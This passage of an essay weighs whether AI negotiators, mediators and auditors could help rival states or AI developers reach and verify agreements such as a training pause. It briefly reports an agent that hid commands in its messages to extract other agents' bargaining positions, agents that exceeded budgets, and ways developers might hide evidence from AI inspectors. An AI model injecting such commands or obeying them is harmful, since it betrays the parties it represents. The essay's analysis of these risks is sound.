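*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. It used exercises from a business-school negotiation course, including one in which a recruiter and a candidate negotiate several terms of a job offer. Each side had a private scoring table, and the researchers compared each deal's combined gain with the largest possible.

Twenty-three pairs of students achieved 87.4 percent of the available gain on average, while pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96.0 percent over 20 runs. GPT-5 therefore captured roughly two-thirds of the gain that the students missed. Other models did worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.4 percent. Zhu and colleagues then added software that tracked the other side's likely preferences and planned each round. This raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90.3 percent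 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86.0 percent, and no model remained significantly worse than the students.

A simple program with access to both scoring tables would have found the best deal almost immediately. PieArena therefore mostly measures how well two negotiators exchange information in six rounds of messages, rather than how quickly they can search for a deal. The GPT-5 agents also had the advantage of negotiating with copies of themselves, whereas two governments might use different models.

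In an exercise about price alone, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the gain against the students. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8 percent just after being coached in how to trade across issues, although the difference was not statistically significant. A government might get some of the benefit of an AI delegate by training its own negotiators.

An agent can understand the other side well and still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price and the warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The study ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement and scored each side's result from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal).

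The combined result rose only from 1.096 when neither agent had the list to 1.148 when both did. When only the seller had it, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The agents' written reasoning showed that they had identified the other side's priorities early, but they often conceded what the other side wanted without getting something they valued in return. The third row of the treaty table has the same pattern. A gives B the access it wants, gets nothing for it, and ends up with 40. The two sides' total is higher than if they had split the difference, but A is worse off.

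The first price that either agent named influenced the final deal much more than what the two sides valued. Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. The study used two open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, so stronger models may do better. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), however, reports that agents open with extreme offers, adapt less than people do and don't negotiate better when the underlying model is more capable. But it tested only small OpenAI models, and the wide gap between models in PieArena suggests that the choice of model matters a good deal.

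### Fewer breakdowns

Delegates could also help by keeping talks from collapsing. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Each agent negotiated with every other over a job, a tenancy and the sale of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

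Agents instructed to be friendly and sympathetic created more joint value in the negotiations with several issues because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, friendliness made no significant difference to the joint value, and friendly agents took less for themselves. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", instructed to use ruthless tactics, struggled because the other agents so often walked away.

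Before each negotiation, the overall winner worked out its aims, how much each issue mattered, when it should walk away and what the other side might want. It reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value. Good human negotiators prepare similarly when they have time, so the result supports the view that people miss deals because their time and attention are limited.

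Patience may be another advantage. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that an AI agent can stay friendly when the other side is hostile, and can start the next negotiation unaffected by the last. That could be useful in talks between governments that dislike each other. But if no deal would be better for both sides than walking away, patience wouldn't help, and a delegate too keen to agree could do damage. Zhu and colleagues only admitted models to PieArena if they walked away from an impossible deal. One model that passed still accepted terms worse than no deal in 5 percent of its later negotiations.

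The agent that took the most for itself in the competition used a different method, hiding commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. Few governments would send an AI agent into arms-control talks if a rival could extract their positions this way.

### Where bandwidth really is the bottleneck

Companies already use AI to make deals that people would never have got round to. Vaccaro and colleagues report that in 2022 Walmart began using an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. This fits Coase's account well, because improving each contract was worthwhile but would not have justified a negotiator's time.

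*When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that automation lets systematic errors spread across transactions along with the gains. Cosentino and colleagues summarise a study by Zhu et al. (2025) of AI agents that buy and sell for consumers. Stronger models got noticeably better results than weaker ones, and some agents exceeded their budgets or agreed to unreasonable deals. People who can afford only a weak agent might therefore pay more for the same goods. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft, in which both buyers and businesses use agents. Researchers can use it to measure how much such markets benefit people and how easily someone can manipulate the agents.

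Walmart has too few people to negotiate all of its thousands of small supplier contracts, whereas two governments negotiating a single treaty on advanced AI can assign hundreds of officials to it for years. If those officials fail to find an agreement, the reason is probably not a lack of time. Too little staff time is a more plausible reason when the states are small, or when the talks have many parties and a long agenda.

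### What diplomats have tried

Delegates at climate talks can face more than 120 agenda items in a few days and over 100,000 pages of material, according to *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025), a World Economic Forum article by the founders of the start-up ComplexChaos. In July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries tried the company's software in Bonn. It asked them structured questions, pointed out perspectives they had overlooked and combined their answers.

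According to the founders, 91 percent of participants said they had gained insights they would otherwise have missed, and coordination took 60 percent less time. The founders have a product to sell, and they don't say how many people took part or provide a comparison with a group that worked without AI. Even if the figures are accurate, they describe how a group of countries prepared its position, and nobody measured whether those countries later got a better deal.

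CSIS has gone further towards proposing terms. Its peace-agreement simulator draws on expert assessments, media analysis and an archive of 374 peace agreements, according to UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, an account of an article in *The Economist*. Users enter their priorities, and the model drafts an agreement and estimates how acceptable each part would be to the main parties. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the New START nuclear treaty, thought AI had great potential in security talks.

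The archive contains only deals that people found, so it is less useful for finding agreements they missed. The parties may also reject a draft that the model predicts they will accept. In other simulations that UNIAN mentions, Llama used force 45 percent of the time, while some models were too accommodating. A delegate with either tendency would misjudge what its government wanted.

Some officials use AI to help only their own side. According to Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*, the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev said in November 2026 that AI could draft a diplomatic agreement and then suggest how to make it reflect Russia's position better, but he didn't say whether he had used it in the talks on Ukraine. If both sides do this, each will have a stronger case for its own terms, but they won't necessarily be closer to a trade.

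Current chatbots still give poor advice, at least on violent conflicts. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), from the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), reports a second test of six AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on three real conflict scenarios. The systems had improved in a year, but none reached the pass mark of 50 points. The test covered chatbots, not specialised negotiating systems, so it may understate what a well-built tool could do.

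Researchers have also begun to simulate bargaining between states. *TradeWar* (2026) has AI agents negotiate over trade, but it describes the setting as stylised and not intended to guide real policy.

### A state has more than one mind

In nearly all these experiments, each negotiator starts with precisely defined goals. But a state's position depends on arguments between ministries, the armed forces, companies and political parties, and it can change when different groups win those arguments.

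The trade that gives A and B 80 points each would require A's intelligence service to let B's inspectors in. Suppose the service puts 90 of its own 100 points on narrow access and 10 on the compute limit. The trade is then worth 10 points to the service, compared with 50 if the states split the difference. An agreement can be a Pareto improvement for the two states and still make a powerful part of one of them much worse off. If the service can block the treaty, A's delegate also needs to know how the service assigns its points, and may have to offer it something.

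A state may not have a consistent preference to discover. Suppose three ministries rank packages X, Y and Z from best to worst. The defence ministry ranks them X, Y, Z; the trade ministry ranks them Y, Z, X; and the foreign ministry ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three ministries then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so whichever package the delegate brings home, a majority would rather have another one. Every ministry has already answered truthfully, so better interviews can't solve this, and somebody has to decide whose view counts.

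Preferences also shift during talks. If spies stole a model from one of A's laboratories, A might worry more about foreign inspectors and put only 40 points on the compute limit and 60 on access. The trade would then be worth 40 points to A, less than splitting the difference. An AI delegate could search for a new package within minutes, faster than a human team. But it would first need new instructions, and A's ministries might take weeks to agree on them.

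Rivals may also mind each other's gains. A job candidate loses nothing when the recruiter does well, but a state that fears its rival may subtract some of the rival's points from its own. If A subtracts half of B's points, the trade is worth 40 points to A and splitting the difference is worth 25, so A should still trade. But if each side subtracts all of the other's points, whatever one gains the other loses, so no agreement can make both better off.

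The experiments so far are therefore more relevant to talks within one side than to talks between rivals. The Habermas Machine helped people with different opinions write a common statement, and the Bonn software helped a group of countries prepare. A government could use similar tools to get its ministries to agree on a position, or to find out what its citizens would accept. The United Nations did something similar in Libya in late 2020, when it used the Remesh platform to collect the views of thousands of people during the peace process. Investor.bg's *АІ може да анализира кризи, но неможа да договаря мир*, a reprint of a Bloomberg column, says the platform worked on ordinary mobile phones and in local dialects, and so reached more people than traditional consultations could.

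This may matter a lot, though it is a more modest job than finding a treaty that everyone else has missed, because a delegation with vague or contradictory instructions can't make the trade in the second row even if its members see it.

### What a convincing test would measure

A good test would count the deals that experts missed and that principals then accepted. A package that experts had already considered and rejected isn't a discovery, and if a package scores well on paper, the score may still leave out the principals' reasons for refusing it.

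Researchers could start with a real negotiation that has many issues and experienced negotiators on both sides. The negotiators would first record the best package they could find. An AI system and a second team of experts, working from the same information, would then each propose another. The second team is needed to tell whether any improvement came from AI or from another look at the problem. The principals would compare the packages without knowing who had produced them, and then decide whether to sign.

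Some of the negotiations should have no possible agreement, so that the researchers can check that the system reports this instead of inventing a deal. They should also ask the principals again after several months, when ministers may have changed and opponents at home have had time to object. Testing on past negotiations would take less work, but a model may have read about how they ended.

Suppose an AI system finds a package that scores better than the experts' best in 20 of 40 negotiations, and the principals accept three of them. Three extra agreements could be very valuable. The 17 refusals would also be informative, because the researchers could ask the principals why they refused. If the system had usually misunderstood what they wanted, better ways of asking about their preferences might help. If they liked the terms but didn't trust the other side to keep them, a better search for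 packages would have made no difference.

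## Can an AI mediator get rivals to reveal what they know?

An AI mediator can find a trade between compute limits and inspections only if both states tell it the truth about their priorities. In Forethought's sketch, the mediator shares its proposal but none of the secrets it has heard, which is meant to make honesty safe. In ordinary negotiations a trusted third party could run the system. For higher stakes, Forethought would like cryptographic protection and code that everyone can read.

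A party might keep quiet because it fears that its secret will spread. A developer that describes an unreleased model may be helping a rival to copy it, and a mediator that cannot leak would remove this danger. But a party may also lie to get better terms, and secrecy does not remove that motive because the mediator still uses what it hears to set the terms.

### Why lying to a discreet mediator can pay

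Suppose developer A offers to pay developer B to pause for a year. The pause would cost B $400 million. A values it at somewhere between nothing and $1 billion, and B considers every figure in that range equally likely. Both report their figures to a mediator, which keeps them secret. If A's figure is higher, the mediator arranges the pause and sets the payment halfway between the two.

If both are honest, B has a 60 percent chance of a deal and gains $90 million on average, counting no deal as zero. If B claims that the pause would cost it $600 million, its chance of a deal falls to 40 percent, but the payment is higher, so its average gain rises to $120 million. B therefore has a reason to lie, and A has a similar reason to understate what the pause is worth. If the pause is actually worth $500 million to A, B's lie prevents a deal that would have benefited both, even though nobody has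 leaked anything.

Perhaps the mediator just needs a better rule than splitting the difference. A better rule does help, but only up to a point.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller, one buyer and a single object that they cannot divide. Their result depends on several conditions:

- Each side knows its own valuation but only the probabilities for the other's, and the two valuations are independent.
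- Each valuation could lie anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a good deal exists.
- Both sides care only about their average gain.
- Each side can refuse to take part if, knowing its own valuation, it expects to lose.
- No outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can produce every trade in which the buyer values the object more than the seller does. In the pause example, A is the buyer, B is the seller and the object is B's pause.

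The theorem covers every possible procedure because of an argument called the revelation principle. Any bargaining game can be replaced by a mediator that asks both sides for their true valuations and then makes the moves they would have made for themselves. Neither side gains by lying, because the mediator would then make worse moves on that side's behalf. So if no such mediator can arrange every good trade, no other procedure can either, even one run by a mediator more intelligent than a human.

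In the standard case, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (for the pause, 1 is $1 billion). A trade could benefit both sides half the time, and the average gain over all cases is 1/6.

*18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a section of an economics textbook, explains why this is too little to keep both sides honest. If every mutually beneficial trade happens, a buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v*. A buyer with a slightly higher value could pretend to have value *v*, trade just as often at the same price, and keep the difference. To prevent this, the procedure must let the buyer's expected gain rise with its value at the rate *v*. The expected gain is then *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers, equal to the whole expected gain from trade. The seller needs another 1/6 for the same reason, so keeping both sides honest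 requires twice the gain that the trades produce.

An outsider could pay the missing 1/6, which is about $167 million per negotiation in the pause example. It would pay this whether or not a deal followed. Other governments might still think this worth paying if a pause also made their own people safer.

Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. This happens in (3/4)² / 2 = 9/32 of cases, while value exceeds cost in 1/2 of cases. So 7/16 of the worthwhile deals fail, but they are the ones with the least to gain. The gap *d* between value and cost has density 1 − *d*, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. That is about 84 percent of the 1/6 that would be gained if every worthwhile deal went through.

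| Procedure | Value must exceed cost by | Deals, as a share of all cases | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every good deal, with a subsidy | any amount | 50% | 100% |
| The best without a subsidy | 1/4 | 28% | 84% |
| The most profitable for a broker | 1/2 | 12.5% | 50% |

The last row describes a broker who controls the only channel between the two sides and wants to make as much money as possible. The broker keeps half of the gain that remains, so the buyer and seller together get only a quarter of what was possible. That is a good reason for rivals not to let a private company own their mediator and charge what it likes.

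The middle row requires the mediator to sometimes reject deals that it knows would benefit both sides. Suppose the pause is worth $600 million to A and costs B $400 million. Both would gain from a payment of $500 million, but the mediator has to report that there is no deal, because the gap is less than $250 million. If it made exceptions, both sides would expect them and go back to exaggerating. A language model trained to be as helpful as possible may be poorly suited to this job.

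The honest mediator also does no better than two people who lie in the right way. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied a game in which both sides name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the equilibrium they found, both sides shade their prices, and they trade in exactly the same cases and at the same prices as with the honest mediator. The deal between A and B would fail because A would offer about $483 million for the pause and B would ask for about $517 million.

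The limit disappears if everyone already knows that a deal is worthwhile. If both sides know that the pause would cost B less than $400 million and is worth more than $500 million to A, they can agree that A will pay B $450 million without revealing anything further. So the theorem matters most for agreements with small or doubtful gains. If Katzke and Futerman are right that both the United States and China would clearly gain from joint restraint, lying about valuations is probably not their main problem.

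### Can the parties escape the theorem?

Forethought concedes that, because of impossibility theorems, lying to the mediator will sometimes be a party's best strategy. It hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps, gains little, or is hard to do well. A reader commenting on the sketches asked how this would work. As the reader understood the theorems, some loss is unavoidable, so a designer might as well accept it and make honesty the best policy.

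One reply pointed out that the theorems assume rational play, but real negotiators have limited time and skill. If the best lie depends on small details of the procedure that they cannot work out, they may exploit each other less than the theory predicts. The person who suggested this added that it might not work.

Limited rationality seems unlikely to prevent lying when AI delegates do the negotiating, since they supply the calculation that people lack. Finding B's best lie in the pause example takes one line of calculus, and for a harder procedure a delegate could try thousands of lies in simulation. Limited rationality is more likely to help when people talk to the mediator themselves.

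Another reply in the same discussion suggested reputation, repeated dealings, more parties and more issues, but said it had no theorem to cite for them. It also mentioned a claim that the losses are small in practice. One reader skimmed a paper on this claim and found that it assumed only a few possible valuations on each side, whereas real valuations can take many values. This difference matters a lot, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's own counterexample shows. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every good trade. But no procedure can produce every good trade once there is even a small probability spread over all the values in between.

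Repeated dealings help if lying in one deal hurts a party in later ones. The reader mentioned credit scores and gossip as ways people already carry information from one deal to the next. A mediator could compare what B said a pause would cost with what it did cost, and trust B less next time if the claim was false. But the mediator would have to remember past deals, and the usual way to protect secrets is to erase everything afterwards. It could perhaps keep a single score for each party and delete the rest. Reputation will also do little to keep parties honest in an agreement they expect to make only once, with their survival at stake.

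In ordinary markets, the loss per person shrinks towards zero as more buyers and sellers join, and the textbook section describes one buyer and one seller as the worst case. A buyer with many sellers to choose from has little to gain by haggling. A treaty between a handful of states with advanced AI gets almost none of this benefit, because there are few other superpowers to turn to if one asks too much. Extra parties can even make things worse when everyone benefits from a pause whether or not they contributed to it, because each has a reason to claim that it hardly cares.

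### More issues help only in some combinations

Adding issues to the negotiation is the most natural remedy in diplomacy. One method is to give each state 100 points to divide among many issues, so that it cannot call all of them vital. This works best when the issues are numerous, similar and unrelated. In a treaty with two or three big issues, a state can still get a better bargain by allocating its points in a way that misrepresents its priorities.

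*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) examined the smallest case, with two parties, two different assets and payments between them. It found that full efficiency can be achieved, but only if the assets and their ownership fit together in a particular way.

| | One party owns both assets | Each party owns one asset |
|---|---|---|
| **The assets are worth more together** | impossible | possible |
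| **The assets can partly replace each other** | possible | impossible |

Suppose the assets are advanced chips and the electricity to run them. If A has the chips and B has the electricity, each may value the complete set enough to pay more than the other would accept for its half. If A has both, splitting them makes no sense, so the two sides are back to bargaining over a single bundle. With two interchangeable data centres, a deal is easier when one side owns both, because it might be willing to sell one.

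So a mediator cannot get rivals to be honest just by adding topics to the negotiation. It would have to find assets that the right parties already own, and states would have to be willing to trade those assets for money.

Another possible way around the theorem is to trade something that comes in any quantity. The textbook section notes that Preston McAfee showed in 1991 that the theorem can fail in this case. A pause can last any number of days, so it may be easier to bargain over than an indivisible object, but it would be rash to rely on this without working out the particular case.

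### Evidence instead of claims

The theorem assumes that the mediator has to take each side's word. An AI mediator might not have to, because it could examine evidence that a party would never show to its rival. In 1904, Japan could not explain its strength without spoiling its plan. A mediator that both sides trusted could have studied Japan's army and plan, then told the Tsar only how likely Japan was to win.

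Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Mediated Disclosure*, model a mediator between a party that has evidence and a party that has to decide what to do. They show that if every type of informed party has some piece of evidence that only that type could produce, the mediator can bring about any pattern of decisions that the deciding party would be willing to follow. The mediator can use the evidence to verify the informed party's type, then choose how much to pass on. A party that withholds its evidence gets the outcome it likes least, so it has no reason to hold back.

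This works if parties of every type want the same thing. If different types want different things, the result also requires that no two types rank any pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Otherwise, there may be no outcome bad enough to deter every type from staying silent.

An AI developer can only partly meet the evidence condition. A developer with a very capable model can prove it by letting the mediator run the model. But a developer that has fallen behind cannot easily prove that, because a leading developer could show the mediator an old model and hide its new one. The mediator can therefore catch a developer that exaggerates its lead but not one that conceals it. Partial evidence can still be useful, as Whitmeyer and Zhang show that in some situations a single message that rules out at least one type is enough for mediation to improve on direct disclosure.

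Evidence is also more useful for showing what a party can do than what it wants. A company might open its accounts to prove what a pause would cost. A government has no comparable document showing how much it would give up for a treaty, and it may have drafted even its delegate's written instructions to mislead the mediator.

### Signing up before knowing the answer

Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders can pay each other. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, instead studied a mediator that can only collect reports and recommend actions. They found that such a mediator can achieve nothing for some kinds of preferences.

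The main example is firms that compete on price. Each knows its own costs and would like its rivals to charge more. A firm could encourage this by claiming to have high costs. Firms with low costs have the most to gain from the lie, because they earn the largest margin on every extra sale. The mediator can offer nothing that would make them tell the truth, so having one makes no difference.

If the firms know their own demand instead of their costs, a mediator can sometimes get them to report it honestly by giving them information in return. Firms that report low demand learn something about their rivals, which makes up for the lower prices those rivals will charge. This works only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. When it works, no firm is worse off than without the mediator.

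Dai and Merotto also consider firms that decide whether to give the mediator access to their data before they know what the data will show. If they grant access, the mediator reads the data directly, so they cannot misreport it. When sharing information can raise the firms' total gains, this arrangement always does better than asking them to report the data once they know it.

AI developers could try something similar. Two of them could connect a mediator to their test results before a training run, when neither knows who will be ahead, and agree on what it may report. The mediator would then already have access by the time one of them had something to hide. This looks more promising to me than any scheme for questioning them afterwards, though a developer could still hide a second set of tests. The arrangement would also have to prevent developers from disconnecting the mediator when the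 results came in.

### Telling a secret without giving it away

Even a party that wants to be honest may be afraid to reveal what it knows. An inventor cannot sell an idea without describing it, but once a buyer has heard it, the buyer no longer needs to pay. Economists call this the disclosure paradox and usually credit it to Kenneth Arrow. An AI developer would face the same problem if it wanted to prove to its rivals that it had found a dangerous capability, since the proof might teach them how to build it.

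*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that runs a program without letting even the computer's owner see inside. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a certificate of which program is running. The inventor's agent describes the invention in full, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the system releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the conversation.

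Suppose an invention is worth $100 million with an investor's help and $40 million without it. With no protection against the investor taking the idea, the inventor keeps it secret and makes $40 million. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, AI agents split the extra $60 million equally, so the investor pays the inventor $70 million and keeps $30 million. The arrangement still works if the agents make some mistakes, as long as the investor limits what its agent may spend and the inventor's agent can refuse a low offer.

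The parties have to trust the chip, the program and their own agents. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that real hardware is imperfect. In a side-channel attack, for example, an attacker infers the secret from traces such as timing or power use. They suggest dividing the secret among chips from several providers, so that an attacker would need the pieces from at least a set number of chips.

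This gives less protection the more a secret is worth. Suppose three providers would have to collude, each has a 50 percent chance of being caught, and each loses $1 billion if any of them is caught. All three would escape detection one time in eight. By Stephenson and colleagues' formula, collusion then doesn't pay for secrets worth less than $21 billion.

That would cover most inventions, but it gives much less assurance for a secret that might decide who gains a lasting military advantage. A government can also order a provider on its territory to cooperate and promise to protect it from any penalty. If only one side's companies make the best secure chips, the other side would have to trust its rival's hardware with its most sensitive facts.

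*NDAI Agreements* is theoretical, and the first tests of the idea with language models are discouraging. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) describes a version of the board game Diplomacy in which AI players could negotiate in protected conversations. The players formed fewer and weaker alliances and exchanged fewer messages, although the researchers had expected more alliances.

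Bottazzi and Park had ten AI models play the seller of an invention in a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| What the seller's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No secure environment | 0.303 |
| A secure environment, without proof | 0.445 |
| A secure environment, and a check confirms it | 0.468 |
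| A secure environment, but the check fails | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim was enough to make the agents more open, and proof added very little on average. But the models varied widely. When the check succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.6's openness rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.569 to 0.163. All ten models revealed less when the check failed.

This is worrying for a government because its delegate might reveal secrets if a rival falsely convinces it that the room is safe, or might stay silent in a room that is safe. The government could reduce the problem by doing its own check of the hardware and giving the delegate firm instructions. Bottazzi and Park did not use real secure hardware, because nobody outside it could have read the agents' answers to score them. Their experiment therefore tested how agents react to evidence about security, not the security itself.

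### Agents that inspect and forget

A milder form of the same idea applies to buying information. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) simulates a marketplace where AI agents read documents before deciding whether to buy them, and forget the ones they reject. Agents got better results when they could inspect documents first and when they had larger budgets. The paper also identifies biases that made the language models choose irrationally, and tests ways to reduce them.

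The seller in such a market has to trust whoever runs the buyer's agent to delete its memory and keep no copy. Even if a simulation shows that inspection is useful, it cannot establish that a rival's intelligence service would delete the information. Secure hardware could give some assurance of deletion, but it has the weaknesses already described.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could avoid the need for forgetting by proving a single fact about a secret and revealing nothing else. Stephenson and colleagues see two drawbacks. First, the buyer has to know what to ask. Someone shopping for a forklift might receive proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds when the product is an elephant. Second, the fact being proved may itself be the valuable part of the secret. During the Second World War, learning only that the Americans had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction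 would have helped a rival programme avoid dead ends.

The terms of a deal can also reveal a secret. Under the best procedure without a subsidy, the payment is one-third of the sum of A's value, B's cost and $500 million. If the pause is worth $800 million to A and costs B $400 million, A pays about $567 million. A knows its own value and the rule, so it can calculate B's cost exactly. If there is no deal, A still learns that the pause would have cost B more than $550 million. The mediator could obscure B's cost by adding a random amount to the payment, but any proposal that depends on a secret is likely to reveal something about it.

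### Disclosure on condition

Two parties may not need a mediator if each will reveal its secret only when the other does the same. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, applies the idea of programs that read each other to this problem. A program might disclose its owner's military strength only if the other program would do the same and would not use the information to demand better terms. If both programs meet this condition, both disclose, and the parties can agree on a deal that reflects their actual strengths.

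This kind of conditional program removes the need to trust a third party, but each side must be sure that what the other discloses is true. So far it is supported only by proofs about idealised programs. A government could also ignore the program's output, as with any conditional program, but here it could do so after learning its rival's true strength.

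## Can AI check compliance without exposing secrets?

A developer that has agreed to pause can still cheat, so its rival will want to monitor it. To tell a permitted experiment from a forbidden training run, an inspector has to read code and logs that a competitor would like to copy. Forethought considers monitoring a bottleneck in international coordination, and hopes that an AI inspector could look at everything and report only whether the developer is complying.

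### How much checking is enough?

In the pause-or-race table, each developer gets 10 if both pause, 4 if both race, and 12 if it races while the other pauses. Suppose an inspector catches cheating in time with probability *d*, and both developers race if it does. Cheating then yields 12 − 8*d* on average, which is no better than the 10 from pausing once *d* reaches 0.25. An inspector that misses three-quarters of all cheating can therefore still remove the gain from cheating.

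False alarms raise the required *d* because they make honesty less rewarding. If they end the pause with probability *f*, an honest developer averages 10 − 6*f*, and *d* has to reach 0.25 + 0.75*f*, which is 0.40 when *f* = 0.2. An inspector that raised alarms at random would deter nobody, because cheaters would be no more likely to trigger one than honest developers.

The size of the prize matters much more than false alarms do.

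| Payoff from racing alone | Detection needed with no false alarms | Detection needed if false alarms end 20% of honest pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 40% |
| 20 | 63% | 70% |
| 100 | 94% | 95% |

With Drexler's payoffs, 5 percent was enough, because he thinks cooperation is worth nearly as much as victory. People who disagree about whether verification is good enough may actually disagree about how much someone could gain by cheating.

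Detection also has to come early. If a forbidden run takes three months and the inspector's findings arrive after four months, *d* is zero no matter how accurate they are.

Cheating stops being the better choice at a 25 percent detection rate only if the partner is certain to pause. A developer that doubts its partner needs a higher rate, since its payoff is only 1 if the other cheats undetected. With no false alarms and a detection rate of 50 percent, pausing is the better choice for A if it thinks B is more than 43 percent likely to pause. At 75 percent detection, that figure falls to 16 percent.

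### What structured transparency adds to inspection

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls a system structurally transparent to the extent that it enforces agreed rules about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

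With most ways of sharing information, you can't control what somebody does with a document once you've shown it to them, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. You also usually have to reveal more than the fact in question, which is the bundling problem. For example, if you prove your age with a driving licence, you also reveal your address. A trusted third party can help with both problems, but then somebody has to monitor that party.

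*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 START nuclear treaty as perhaps the closest precedent for a treaty limiting AI, and notes START's detailed technical rules for verification. But checking compliance without exposing secrets was easier under START, because inspectors could count a rival's missiles without learning how to build one. Inspectors who read a rival's training code may well learn how to train its model.

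Trask and colleagues break the problem into five requirements. For a pause between A and B, they would mean roughly this:

- Input privacy: whoever runs the check cannot see A's code.
- Output privacy: B cannot work backwards from the answers to A's methods.
- Input verification: B can tell that the data really came from A's laboratories.
- Output verification: B can tell that the inspector ran the agreed checks.
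- Flow governance: neither side can change the rules alone.

Privacy requirements often conflict with verification requirements, since the easiest way to prove compliance to another party is to show it the data. Trask and colleagues think newer cryptographic tools can ease this conflict a good deal, though they doubt anything will ever fully solve the copy problem, which is that anyone who receives data can copy and reuse it.

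In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Drexler lists parts that states could use to build such a system: limits on the number of questions, filters on what people may ask, time limits on access, and permissions that need several parties' keys. Washington and Moscow have already used some of these. They let each other fly surveillance aircraft over military sites, but restricted the number of flights and the types of camera. They also exposed their missile silos to each other's satellites.

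AI would add an inspector that can follow any clue through the raw data and still report only the agreed kinds of finding.

### An auditor that answers and deletes

If developers A and B agreed to a pause, they could use Forethought's AI auditor to check compliance. The two developers would first agree on questions, such as whether A has started any training run above a certain size since 1 November. A would then give the auditor access to all its data, including logs, code and purchasing records. The auditor would look through the data and ask for anything important that seemed to be missing, such as the logs for a week in which A used an unusual amount of electricity.

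The auditor then sends both sides a report with its answers. It also reports how adequate its access was and whether it noticed any attempt to mislead it. Finally, the operators delete A's data from the auditor's servers. B would go through the same process in return.

The statement about access matters because a cheat would rather withhold a file than hand over proof of a violation. A treaty can attach consequences to the auditor's doubts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal as a breach.

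A working prototype exists for a much less dangerous task. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that reads a private collection of files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks any other output. Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits, far too few to reconstruct a model or even a 256-bit encryption key.

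The limit applies to each session, though, so weekly sessions could reveal 4,160 bits in a year. It also restricts only the amount of information, regardless of its value. A yes-or-no answer about whether a new training method works could save a rival months of experiments, so the parties would still have to screen the questions.

Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. The auditor saw the code, and a second AI system that saw only the paper questioned the auditor. When Rowstron paired each paper with the wrong code, the system detected the mismatch every time. It also detected that a draft of Rowstron's own paper described a limit on questions, which he had not yet implemented.

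It was less consistent on vaguer questions, such as whether the code was of production quality. Pairing the code with the wrong paper should not have affected these answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Whether a run exceeded a size limit is a fairly precise question, but deciding whether an experiment counts as forbidden research is closer to the vague ones, and a treaty that depended on it could produce a lot of false alarms.

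Rowstron also tested the prototype under easy conditions, since the code's owners had no reason to deceive anyone. He did not check every answer by hand, and he simulated the secure hardware. The auditor sent the data to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so an outside company could see it. A smaller model could run entirely inside secure hardware, but it would be a weaker auditor.

Limiting the auditor to four answers also conflicts with Forethought's design, in which the auditor explains its doubts about access. "Unsure" reveals little, but B needs to know whether the auditor couldn't access one unimportant log or half the data centre.

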